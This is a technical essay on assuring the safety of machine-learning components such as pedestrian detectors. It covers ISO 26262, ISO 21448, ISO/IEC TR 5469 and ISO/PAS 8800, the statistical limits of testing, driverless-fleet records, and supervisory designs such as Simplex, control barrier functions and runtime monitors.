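A valve has few failure modes, so an analyst can list them all, decide which are dangerous and estimate how often each occurs. A learned person detector also has few failure modes at the level of outputs. It can miss a person, report one who isn't there, report the wrong location or respond too late. Salay and colleagues conclude that machine learning has some distinctive faults, such as a bad training set, but no distinctive failure modes. On their account, a fault can only make incorrect outputs more frequent, so the existing failure analysis applies.

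Analysts can list a failure such as "misses a person", but the listing does not show when a miss will happen or how many kinds of scene can cause one, and designers need this information to choose a remedy. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends fault models that cover the data sets, the network, the learning process and the link between learning and the safety work. Analysts go through each element with guide words, as they would for a chemical plant. The resulting list is complete only at the chosen level of detail. For example, the entry "training data lacks some kinds of pedestrian" is true of every detector and does not identify the missing kinds.

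Failures in learned components are also harder to detect. The hardware calculations give credit for dangerous failures that diagnostics catch, such as a broken sensor wire, which is easy to catch because the signal disappears. Learned classifiers often fail silently, giving a confident wrong answer. Unless designers add an independent check, they have to count most misses as dangerous and undetected.

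Learned components do not make random hardware failures harder to handle, so the older methods for these failures still work well. Studies cited in the Bureau of Indian Standards text found that deep networks are not very vulnerable to soft errors, which are temporary changes to stored bits, and engineers can measure the effect of these errors by deliberately altering weights.

### From the tested image to the next one

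A tester who tries the pressure trip at 10.4, 10.5 and 10.6 bar can reasonably expect it to work at 10.55 too, because the program makes a single comparison. In conventional software, the structure of the code usually matches the structure of the problem, so a few tests can cover many inputs. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, most data-driven AI lacks that correspondence, so many existing test techniques are inefficient or do not work.

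Suppose testers describe street scenes by ten factors, such as light, rain, clothing, posture and distance, with five values for each, which gives nearly 10 million combinations. A standard method for ordinary software uses a few dozen tests that together cover every pair of values from different factors. That is enough if failures depend on only one or two factors at a time and if the result for each value also holds for similar values. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network, which might recognise people in dark coats, people in the rain and people pushing bicycles but miss someone in a dark coat pushing a bicycle in the rain.

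Adversarial examples are the best-known evidence that a network can respond differently to similar inputs. An attacker uses optimisation to find a change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a quite different answer. Researchers have achieved similar effects by putting stickers on physical objects. Training on such images makes a network more resistant, but later attacks defeated several other published defences. Researchers have proved for some networks that no small change can alter the answer, but extending these proofs to large networks remains difficult.

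Adversarial examples refute the guarantee that a network treats similar inputs alike, but they do not show how often that guarantee fails on an ordinary road. An attacker finds them by searching for the worst possible change to an input, and the networks they fool are generally robust to random noise. To protect against accidents, engineers have to measure how often the guarantee fails under realistic changes such as fog, glare and dirt on the lens.

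### Roads that differ from the tests

A test result describes the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 1% at night. If a tenth of the test encounters happen at night, the measured miss rate is 0.19%. If 40% of encounters happen at night in winter, the same detector misses 0.46%, more than twice the measured rate.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes data drift from concept drift. In data drift, the inputs move away from those used in training, for instance because the seasons change or a replacement sensor has slightly different characteristics. In concept drift, the right answer changes although the inputs look the same. The text gives the example of a system that keeps people at a safe distance from a machine. If someone speeds the machine up, the distance that used to be safe may be too short.

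Machine learning depends on this premise more heavily than ordinary software does. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, describe the usual assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. Under this assumption, a good test score supports claims only about other inputs from that distribution. They propose giving each classifier an applicability domain, within which its error rates must stay below set limits, and letting it abstain outside that domain. The operational design domain of an automated car is a coarse version of this, since it can exclude snow or motorways but cannot easily exclude unfamiliar clothing.

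Rare but dangerous events are also difficult to test. Testers can include them in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This gives more information about these events, but engineers then have to reweight the failure rate by how often each event occurs on the road before it describes normal use. For the rarest events, that frequency may be a guess.

### A component that stays the same

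A detector with frozen weights satisfies the last premise until someone updates it. Designers have to retrain it to keep up with changing streets, but evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Some systems keep learning while in use, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that they can drift from their original specification and are hard to validate.

Part 7 of IEC 61508 describes how designers can use records of past operation to support a higher SIL for software. Kaindl and Kramer point out that the method requires the software to be exactly the same. After a small change to conventional software, an engineer can often argue that only one function is affected and test that function thoroughly. The same argument is weak for a retrained model, because retraining may alter every weight. A company that retrains its detector every month has, strictly speaking, at most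 a month of operating history for the version on the road.

### What became of ISO 26262's software methods

Salay and colleagues made the first well-known attempt to count how much of ISO 26262 still applies to learned components. The first edition of the standard listed 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual units of software. Salay and colleagues sorted these 34 into techniques that apply directly, techniques that need adapting and techniques that make no sense for a learned component.

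About 40% of the techniques did not apply at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes does not apply because a network has no variable names in that sense. A walk-through, in which reviewers step through the code, would need adapting. Boundary tests apply unchanged because they treat the component as a closed box. Fault injection also applies unchanged, since testers can break links in the network. The highly recommended techniques that carried over were mostly those for the lower ASILs.

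In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki extended the analysis to all 83 methods they now counted in the standard's software part. They assigned one point to each method the standard recommends and two to each it highly recommends, then calculated what share of the points remains usable, averaged over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
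| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

The pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor readable logic, so at most the lower figure in each column applies to it, 26% of the verification recommendations and 52% of those for testing. These percentages count recommendations, not the mistakes that the methods would catch. Being unable to check a design against its requirements is a serious loss for a neural network, whereas doing without a rule about variable names does no harm. Swedish automotive engineers reached a similar judgement in workshops held by Borg and colleagues, where participants confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks).

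Salay and colleagues also advised that the standard should not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate units for lane detection or route planning, and retraining can arbitrarily change any internal structure it has. Tesla and the British company Wayve have since built driving systems largely around end-to-end networks.

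A later report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), assesses IEC 61508's software tables row by row, treating the learned model separately from the software that runs it. Coding standards, suitable programming languages and certified tools apply to the libraries and compiled code much as before, but the report often finds them very difficult to apply to the model. A 40% loss therefore overstates the problem for the component as a whole, since most of its code is conventional, but not for the weights, which determine whether the car detects a pedestrian. The report also says that the rows advising against AI-based fault correction and run-time reconfiguration are under review for future editions.

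Another proposal from 2017 was to state the intent of each requirement, for instance "use accepted techniques that increase clarity", instead of naming techniques that suit only some programming languages. This would remove the bias toward those languages, but assessors would have to decide, without a long record of use to guide them, whether a new technique achieves the intent.

### Harm without any fault

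ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers cases where every part works but the detector still overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in the system's specification or performance.

A performance limit causes no harm until specific circumstances in a scenario expose it. ISO 21448 calls these circumstances a triggering condition. For example, a camera's performance limit might be that it cannot distinguish dark cloth from dark tarmac below a certain light level. A person in a dark coat on an unlit road would then be a triggering condition. Harm occurs only if the car is also close and neither the driver nor the pedestrian avoids the collision.

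Engineers who apply the standard look for such limits and conditions and judge whether the resulting risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the function, for example by adding a radar, lowering the speed at night or excluding unlit roads from the operational design domain. They then test the known conditions, search for others and keep watching for new ones after release. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the assistance seems capable. Salay and colleagues had argued for a wider definition of hazard because of this kind of misuse.

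A shortcoming can also lie in the specification. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, in front of a Waymo taxi. The taxi braked from about 27 km/h to below 10 km/h before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had detected the child immediately, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. If the car did detect the child that early, the detector worked. The federal safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. A better detector would not settle that question, which is about what speed the designers should have specified when parked cars hide the kerb.

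ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can reduce the known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the function. They cannot directly count the unknown ones, but they can use statistics to estimate how often new ones will appear. Suppose test cars drive 100,000 km and meet 50 different triggering conditions, 12 of them exactly once. The Good–Turing method, developed for problems such as estimating unseen species, uses the number of conditions seen once to estimate how often new ones will appear. In this example, it suggests that the cars will meet a new condition roughly every 8,300 km. If the team drove another 100,000 km and this figure hardly changed, releasing the function would be hard to justify.

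The estimate depends on the test routes resembling later use and on someone noticing each unusual condition in the recordings. It also gives harmless and deadly conditions equal weight. ISO 21448 has no equivalent of an ASIL for performance limits. Developers must set and justify acceptance criteria and validation targets for their own function.

Salay and Czarnecki saw a gap in the 2018 draft, which considered performance limits in hazard analysis and whole-vehicle tests but set no requirements for software development. The published standard has an annex on machine learning, but it still mainly helps engineers find the conditions under which a detector fails and does not supply the missing specification.

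### "Test it statistically"

Even if nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like, engineers can measure how often a detector is wrong by testing it on thousands of labelled scenes and counting the errors. This would supply the direct evidence that critics find missing from the technique tables. Kaindl and Kramer argue that safety cases for learned components might eventually be better than those for conventional software, for which engineers usually calculate no failure probability.

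The reply works at moderate targets. By the earlier 3/p formula, showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 pedestrian encounters with no misses. A fleet of 100 taxis, each meeting 20 people a day at close range, would collect these in two days, although engineers would need a separate reference to identify anyone the detector missed.

Learned components are rarely free of errors, so the tester should plan for some. Even a detector that misses 1 in 2,000, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. The number of encounters required rises from 3,000 to about 4,700 with one miss and about 6,300 with two. A tester who keeps collecting data until the result looks good, without having planned for this in advance, no longer has 95% confidence.

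Higher targets make the method impractical. SIL 4 requires a rate below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and supporting that takes 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years to accumulate those hours, with no changes to the software. If a taxi meets two people at close range every hour, a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous misses per hour allows one in 200 million encounters. A detector shown to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 would need a bound 200,000 times lower to meet that limit alone, so other sensors, repeated images and the pedestrians' own caution would have to make up the difference.

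This problem is older than modern machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if software has run for a certain time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is only about an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. They also considered models of how reliability grows as developers remove faults, models of redundant designs, and arguments from good engineering practice. Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they described how each kind of argument ran into limits as the requirements became stricter. Combining them helped, but not enough. Butler and Finelli's conclusion about redundant programs also rules out solving the problem by assuming that two mediocre detectors fail independently.

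*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, even though, according to another part of the standard, very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

The arithmetic also takes for granted that the test conditions match the road and that the trials are independent. In a mailing-list discussion, Bishop (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, gave a simple formula for what happens if such assumptions are in doubt. In the worst case, a component whose test assumptions are wrong fails at every demand, so

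expected failure probability = P(assumptions wrong) × 1 + P(assumptions right) × confidence limit.

Suppose 3,000 encounters without a failure support an upper limit of 0.001 on the failure probability per encounter, but engineers think there is a 5% chance that the test was unrepresentative. If they assume the system would always fail in that case, the expected failure probability is about 0.051, roughly fifty times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance, so a million more encounters of the same kind would barely change it.

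The worst case is too pessimistic for a detector that clearly recognises most people. If we assume a miss rate of 1% instead of 100% when the test is unrepresentative, the result is 0.0015. Even then, beyond a certain number of trials, better evidence that the test resembles the road helps more than a longer test.

Kaindl and Kramer hoped to go further with generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on the data used to build it. A typical bound has the form

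true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. H is the set of models that the training could have produced, D is the training data, and f grows with the complexity of the models. In 2020, the bounds for deep networks still exceeded the measured errors by orders of magnitude. They were of some use for ranking models but not for a safety calculation. They also assume that new data comes from the same distribution as the old, which Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge may stop being true when engineers add hand-picked difficult cases.

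### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless taxis now provide far more data than any test programme could. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for the company, and the comparison depends on how they adjusted the human figures, but the difference is too large to dismiss as chance. The result is good evidence that a system containing learned components can be safer than the drivers it replaces.

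It is much weaker evidence for an integrity level. By September 2025 the fleet had covered 127 million miles. At an average of 25 km/h, that is about 8 million hours, less than 3% of the hours needed to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, even with no failures. Deaths are also too rare to settle the comparison with human drivers. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so ruling out an equally high rate for the fleet would take about 250 million miles without a death.

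The figures also describe the whole car, with its several kinds of sensor, working with its maps and remote staff in cities that Waymo selected. A good record therefore does not show how often the camera network misses someone whom the laser sensor detects. The figures combine more than one version of the software, because Waymo updated its cars throughout the period.

Fleet miles are not independent trials, because all the cars run similar software and an unusual condition can affect many of them at once. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled. Counting these as 1,500 separate failures would greatly overstate the evidence about blackouts, since they all came from one event. Similarly, a million uneventful trips in good weather add almost nothing to what is known about how the cars handle a citywide power cut.

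A fleet with a low crash rate can also fail repeatedly in one situation. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 instances of Waymo taxis illegally passing school buses stopped for children. Waymo had updated its software by 17 November to correct this, but the district reported that at least five of the incidents happened after the update. In December the company recalled more than 3,000 cars. The public record does not show whether a learned component was at fault. Nobody was hurt, so a comparison of injuries would not include these incidents, even though the law is meant to protect children crossing in front of the bus.

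## How standards classify AI components, and how such components are supervised

An assessor who finds a neural network in a safety function has to decide which existing methods still count as evidence and what should replace the others. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, classifies AI components for this purpose. A component's classification depends partly on its role, so designers can change it by giving the protective role to a simpler mechanism.

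### Roles and technology classes

One axis of the scheme is the usage level, which describes what the AI does. The examples here are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system and can decide automatically | The car's pedestrian detector |
| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system but does not decide automatically | A model that looks for wear in the vessel's feed valve and reports it to technicians |
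| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that writes part of the trip's program |
| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller for the vessel's ordinary pressure |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A music recommender on a separate computer in a taxi |

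The other axis is the technology class. A component is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards cover it only in part, but engineers can identify further methods that would achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is in Class III if the existing standards are insufficient and no known methods would achieve that reduction.

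Existing concepts are enough for Class I components in any role. They are also enough for any class at level D, because the safety argument there depends on the separation between the AI and the safety function. At every other level, a Class II component needs additional requirements suited to its role. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives no way to achieve an acceptable risk with Class III components at those levels.

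The pedestrian detector is at A1 and probably in Class II, since the text classifies a very similar camera network that way. The valve model might be in Class I if it is a straight line fitted to closing times, because engineers understand why friction slows a valve and can check the formula. A pressure controller that learned by trial and error and nobody knows how to verify would be at level C in Class III. It would have no recognised route even though it is not part of the trip. The music recommender could be in any class, provided it cannot take memory or processor time from the brakes.

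Level D is also the only level at which a component may keep learning in use; at every other level, learning has to finish before release. A company can retrain its pedestrian detector offline and release the result as a new version, but it can't let each car adjust the detector's weights on the road. The restriction extends to level C because a controller that changes after validation can change how often the trip has to act.

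That indirect effect can be large. Suppose the learned controller loses control of the pressure ten times a year, compared with 0.1 times for the ordinary one. If the alarm and the relief valve work as before, the frequency of ruptures without the trip rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² a year. The trip would then need to meet SIL 4, which process engineers try to avoid, with a PFDavg of 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 0.005.

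A company that wants to use such a controller therefore needs an upper limit on its failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1 failures a year takes about 30 plant-years without a failure, which 30 similar vessels could supply in a year. This evidence would help an assessor, but it would not by itself move the controller out of Class III.

### How a network gets into Class II

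To justify Class II, engineers divide the network's operation into three stages: acquiring inputs and data, learning from the data and human knowledge, and producing outputs. For each stage, they list the properties they want and look for methods and measurements that address each one. For the camera network, the properties include whether anyone can specify a pedestrian's appearance, whether the network is still working in conditions like those it trained on, and whether small disturbances can change its output. One measure for the labelling is to have two people annotate each image independently and a third check a random 10%.

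The Bureau of Indian Standards text also gives the example of a warehouse robot that stops when something comes too close. Cameras feed a network that estimates the distance to each point in the image. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a violation and stops the motors if it finds one. The network is again at A1 and in Class II, but its task is narrower than the car's. It measures distance and does not have to recognise a person, so engineers can check its output with a tape measure. The text suggests mapping the network's performance to existing standards for safety sensors, including the one that covers light curtains.

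The boundary between Class II and Class III is not sharply defined. Engineers can place a component in Class II by finding an available method for each property, but using two annotators per image, for example, does not show that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The text does not specify a failure rate that a Class II component must achieve or a SIL that it may support. A team that applies the criteria generously could probably put almost any network in Class II. The classification therefore seems more useful as a list of questions for the safety case than as a grade.

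### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for vehicles

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a type of document it can issue faster than a full standard. The specification extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in cars, so it covers both a detector that fails because its memory is faulty and one that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as a model that tunes an engine.

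ISO (2024) covers only series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It excludes AI outside the vehicle, although engineers have to consider how that AI interacts with the AI on board. The specification concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the existing standards, so the pedestrian brake keeps its existing ASIL. It does not use the usage levels and classes, although its subject matter corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C. Its main additions concern what happens after engineers assign a safety requirement to a learned component.

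One addition is a life cycle for data sets. Engineers analyse how a data set could make the component unsafe, write requirements for the data, then design, build, verify, validate and maintain the set. For the earlier detector that missed 20% of wheelchair users, a requirement could state how many wheelchair users the training images must include. A reviewer could then notice the shortage by comparing the data with the requirement. This helps only with groups that someone has thought to list, but the V-shaped process gave reviewers no such requirement to check.

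Another addition is that companies plan how to collect data from cars in use and periodically re-evaluate the safety argument. A retrained model must pass validation and approval again before it reaches the cars.

ISO explicitly declines to give detailed requirements for making residual risk acceptably low, because applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. Each project instead builds an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI component is safe enough, with evidence for each step. This resembles McDermid's proposal to rely more on evidence about the finished product.

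An assessor has no technique table to hold companies to, so two companies with the same ASIL D requirement may offer very different evidence. Omitting the table seems right as long as nobody knows how much each technique reduces dangerous misses, because a table would give false precision. But the result then depends heavily on whether the assessor understands machine learning well enough to find the weak step in an argument.

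### What the drafts of IEC 61508 and TS 22440 contain

The third edition of IEC 61508 is likely to contain few rules of its own on AI. The voting draft of Part 3, which covers software, mentions AI only in its scope, in references to outside guidance (IEC, 2025). The draft's new annex on "data driven systems" does not seem to be about machine learning, since its headings concern systems that engineers configure through parameters.

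The voting draft of Part 1 is more specific. It applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned technical specification. It makes no such statement for Class III. A note adds that SILs can apply to hardware running software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore sell a SIL 3 processor for a Class III network, but the rating would cover failures of the processor, not errors by the network such as missing a pedestrian.

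ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to build on TR 5469. ISO/IEC assigned it to a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. Part 1 contains requirements intended for use alongside the functional safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance, and Part 3 contains worked examples. The requirements matter most because TR 5469 contains only descriptions and recommendations, so an assessor cannot fail a product for ignoring it.

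None of this is in force yet, and the wording of all these drafts may still change. According to ISO/IEC, comments on the committee draft of TS 22440's Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. IEC planned to send out the final draft of the software part of IEC 61508 for approval on 24 August 2026. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 and keeps the 2025 wording, it will refer designers of Class II components to a specification that hasn't been published. Until the new edition appears, the 2010 edition applies, and it has no such classes.

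### A simple controller in reserve

Designers who cannot verify a learned component can put a simpler component in charge of safety. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the equipment and a simple, well-verified one stands by. The complex controller was originally newer software that engineers did not yet trust, but it can also be a learned one.

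Suppose a learned planner chooses the speed of a driverless taxi, and the fallback brakes in a straight line. Ten times a second, a monitor takes these steps:

1. It reads the car's speed and the distance to the nearest solid object in its path, from a laser sensor that the planner doesn't control.
2. It works out where the car could be at the next check if the planner behaved as badly as possible.
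3. It checks whether the fallback could still stop the car from there.
4. If so, it passes on the planner's command. If not, it switches to the fallback and keeps it in control until the conditions for returning are met.

At 50 km/h, a fallback that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 16.1 metres to stop the car. The car covers another 4.2 metres if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and 1.4 metres before the monitor's next check. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback when the object is about 21.6 metres away. If the planner might accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check, that distance grows to about 22.4 metres.

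F-16 fighters have a protective system of this general kind, with the pilot as the complex controller. It continuously calculates an escape manoeuvre and takes over only when the aircraft is almost too close to the ground to avoid it. A pilot's behaviour, like a neural network's, is hard to verify, and the system can act even if the pilot has lost consciousness.

Simplex can change a component's AI usage level under TR 5469. If the monitor and the fallback can prevent collisions with solid objects by themselves, the planner is no longer part of that safety function. Its mistakes only make the fallback act more often, so the planner is at level C instead of A1. If the monitor and the fallback contain no AI, they have no AI usage level, and engineers can develop them to ASIL D in the usual way.

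The pedestrian detector is harder to supervise with a simple monitor. A laser sensor can detect a solid object already in the car's path, but its data need further interpretation to predict that a person on the kerb is about to step out. A monitor that made this prediction would need its own pedestrian detector. Simplex therefore works best when the dangerous condition is a physical quantity that a separate sensor can measure.

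### Limits on what the component may do

A supervisor can restrict the learned component instead of replacing it. In this design, which engineers sometimes call a safety cage, the component proposes a command, a conventional program calculates the range of safe commands, and the supervisor changes any command outside the range to the nearest one inside. The European train computer restricts a human driver in a similar way, although it intervenes in stages.

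A fixed range is easy to verify but often too crude, as with the earlier 0.2 g limit on automatic braking. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a tight limit can also remove the reason for using AI, because the component ends up copying the limiter.

A better range depends on how the equipment moves. Control barrier functions provide one way to calculate it. Engineers choose a function h that is positive while the equipment is safe and zero at the boundary. For a car approaching a stationary object, a natural choice is the distance left over after the car has braked to a stop:

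h = d − v²/(2b).

Here d is the distance to the object, v is the speed and b is the deceleration that the brakes can provide. The supervisor then accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it remains. If the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so a car that starts with a positive margin never uses it all up.

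For this car, dh/dt is −v(1 + a/b), where a is the acceleration. The condition therefore becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With b at 6 m/s² and α at 0.5 per second, the supervisor sets these limits for a car travelling at 50 km/h:

| Distance to the object | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 43.9 m | +3.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 23.9 m | −0.8 m/s² |
| 25 m | 8.9 m | −4.1 m/s² |
| 16.1 m | 0 m | −6.0 m/s² |

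The planner can speed up at 60 metres but must brake gently at 40, and at the boundary the supervisor allows only full braking. Full braking always satisfies the condition while h is positive, so the supervisor never requires something the car can't do.

That guarantee depends on b. If the road is icy and the brakes can provide only 1 m/s², the car needs 96 metres to stop from 50 km/h. An object 60 metres away is then too close, but the supervisor would still allow the planner to accelerate. Using the icy figure everywhere would avoid this but make the car very slow in traffic. The calculation also ignores brake delays, and a real design would have to add the distance the car travels during them to the stopping distance.

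Barrier functions keep equipment inside a safe region but do not necessarily bring it back towards the middle. The text therefore suggests also using them to trigger a change of controller. When the margin to the region's edge gets small, the supervisor stops adjusting the learned component's commands and hands control to a conventional controller that restores the margin. The barrier functions then act as the monitor in a Simplex design.

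An envelope cannot account for a pedestrian whom neither the detector nor any other sensor reports, because d is then the distance to something further away and every command looks safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that a backup, an envelope or redundant models with voting may each be sufficient alone. That may be true of a planner, but an envelope alone seems insufficient for a system that has to find people.

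### Monitors of inputs and uncertainty

The remaining approach is to estimate when the detector is likely to be wrong. An input monitor measures how far each image differs from the training data, while an uncertainty monitor measures how uncertain the network's output is. If the score passes a threshold for long enough, the car enters a degraded mode, such as driving more slowly or relying on its other sensors. It returns to normal only after the score has stayed low for a set time.

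Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why monitoring a learned component is harder than monitoring ordinary software. A conventional monitor uses rules to detect a crash, a temporary hardware fault or a departure from the operational design domain. A network can miss a pedestrian with high confidence without triggering any of these rules.

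Running the network many times, with a different random selection of its connections switched off each time, can give a more realistic estimate of its uncertainty. The more the answers vary, the higher the uncertainty. In an example that Mohseni and colleagues cite, a network that steers a car from camera images needed 128 runs for each estimate. If each run took 5 milliseconds and the computer did them one after another, the estimate would take 0.64 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 9 metres.

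Other methods need less computation. A network can learn to abstain when its confidence is low, which makes its remaining answers more accurate but leaves more images without an answer. Mohseni and colleagues also trained a second, "student" network to predict when the steering network would make an error. Such a monitor is itself a learned component, however, and may fail on the same inputs as the network it monitors.

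Input monitors are also limited because a detector can miss pedestrians in familiar conditions and find them in unfamiliar ones. Suppose 5% of pedestrians appear in unfamiliar conditions, and the detector misses 10% of these and 1.6% of the rest, or about 2% overall. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar image and no others would catch only about a quarter of the misses, and the detector would already have found nine in ten of the pedestrians in the flagged images.

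In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues compared monitors on popular image data sets, first by how well they recognised unfamiliar images and then by how well they rejected wrong predictions. Very good results on the first measure could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by that measure did not identify the one that was best at finding errors. A designer should therefore ask what share of the detector's dangerous misses a monitor catches.

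The Bureau of Indian Standards text similarly advises developers to consider which faults a monitor detects, how those faults appear while the system runs, how different monitors perform and what the system does after an alarm. Developers can easily neglect the last point, because a monitor can score well on a data set even if no one has decided how the car should respond.

### What a 90% monitor is worth

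Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians, a monitor catches 90% of those misses, and the fallback works whenever the monitor catches one. The failure rate would then drop from 2% to 0.2%. This factor of ten is the width of one SIL band, which would be a large improvement from a small extra program. If the fallback fails in 5% of the caught cases, the total rises to 0.29%.

The factor of ten is also an average. If the monitor catches 95% of misses by day and 50% at night, it catches about 90% overall when one miss in nine happens at night. If half of the misses in winter happen at night, it catches about 73% that season, and 0.55% of pedestrians remain undetected even if the detector gets no worse.

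False alarms are a bigger problem. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of frames and the camera takes 10 frames a second, the monitor will raise 360 false alarms an hour, and a car that braked for each of them would be unusable.

If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million, so requiring three in a row cuts false responses to about one every 28 hours. But false alarms tend to come in groups, like the detector's own false detections. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the 360 false alarms form about 180 groups, a quarter of which last for three frames or more. The car would then respond needlessly about 45 times an hour.

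The rule also makes the monitor less sensitive. If the monitor catches 90% of misses in each frame, independently of the other frames, it raises three alarms in a row for only 73% of them, which leaves 0.54% of pedestrians unprotected after the first three frames. Accepting two alarms out of three would catch 97% under the same assumption, but it would also produce about seven false responses an hour, even if the false alarms were independent.

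Whether the car should respond at all depends on what fraction of the alarms are real. A taxi that meets two people at close range every hour and misses 2% of them misses one person every 25 hours. If the three-alarm rule still produces 45 false responses an hour, fewer than one response in 1,000 will be to a real miss, even if the monitor catches every miss. By the earlier calculation for an object that might be a person, slowing was worthwhile only above a probability of 0.25%, so the car would do better to ignore this monitor. If the false alarms were independent, nearly half of the responses would be to real misses, and the car should stop. Testers therefore need to report how a monitor's false alarms cluster in continuous video, as well as how many frames it gets wrong.

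### Switching while the safe state is within reach

Simplex, envelopes and input monitors all depend on the equipment still being able to reach a safe state, with whatever still works, at the moment of switching. The Bureau of Indian Standards text makes this point about systems with inertia, which can enter a dangerous state after the backup has taken over. Detection, switching and the fallback's action all have to fit within the fault-tolerant time interval.

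The three-alarm rule can take up to 300 milliseconds, counting the wait for the first frame, and that delay can cause a collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the detector misses them, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond before slowing the car at 10 m/s². If the monitor acts on its first alarm, within 100 milliseconds, the car stops 1.2 metres short of the pedestrian. If the monitor waits the full 300 milliseconds for three alarms, the car hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h.

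Slowing down in advance makes the condition much easier to meet. At 30 km/h, the same car with the three-alarm rule stops in 7.6 metres, with half the distance to spare. Input monitors therefore seem best suited to conditions that develop over seconds or minutes, such as fog, low sun or a dirty lens, because the car can slow down before anyone steps out. A monitor that has to catch a single missed pedestrian needs to be both fast and accurate.

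### The SMIRK safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, to see what a complete safety case for a learned component would look like. They published the case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the software. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, and used ISO 21448 for the vehicle. The car was simulated, and its operational design domain was deliberately minimal.

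SMIRK combined three checks before braking. A radar detected an object ahead, and a neural network classified the camera image to determine whether the object was a pedestrian. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce familiar images and does badly on unfamiliar ones, then tested whether the camera image resembled the training data. SMIRK braked only if the first network detected a pedestrian and the image passed the autoencoder's test.

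The researchers replaced the vague aim of recognising pedestrians with measurable requirements. The network could miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five frames, taken at 10 frames a second, it could miss each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. A network that missed 7% of pedestrians in each frame independently would not meet the second requirement, because only about 96% of sequences would pass, and grouped misses could lower that share.

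As a detector, SMIRK is now mainly of historical interest because its camera network, YOLOv5, is several generations old. Its safety case is still a useful model because outsiders can examine every step from the hazard to the training data. The safety case does not show that the brake would be safe on a real road, and a miss rate of 7% per frame is far above the rates the strictest integrity levels imply.

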